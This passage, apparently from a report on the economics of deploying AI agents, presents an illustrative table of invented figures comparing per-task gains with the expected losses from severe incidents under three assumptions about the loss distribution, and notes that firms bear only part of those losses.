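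The table uses invented figures to show how the firms could report their results. It defines a severe incident as one costing at least $1 million and gives three assumptions about the tail of the loss distribution. The third includes a $1 billion cap because the mean loss would otherwise be infinite. The upper bound on the added rate is cautious because it is based on the assumption that people cause no severe incidents.

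| Result | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 0.7, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain per task (95% interval) | $12 ($8 to $16) | $12 ($8 to $16) | $12 ($8 to $16) |
| Added incidents per ten million tasks (95% upper bound) | 1.25 (9.8) | 1.25 (9.8) | 1.25 (9.8) |
| Mean loss per incident | $3 million | $6 million | $24 million |
| Added expected loss per task (at the upper bound) | $0.38 ($2.93) | $0.75 ($5.86) | $3.01 ($23.60) |
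| Break-even added rate per ten million tasks | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Loss exceeded in one year in 1,000, for a firm with a million agent tasks a year | $52 million | $140 million | About $1 billion |
| Who bears the loss | Firm 40%, customers 60% | Firm 40%, customers 60% | Firm 40%, customers 60% |

With the central estimate of the incident rate, agents are worth using under all three assumptions. At the upper bound, they are worth using under the first two, but under the third they cause a net loss of $11.60 per task when customers' losses are included. The firm bears only 40% of the $23.60 expected loss, about $9.40, so it would still gain about $2.60 per task and have a financial reason to keep using them.
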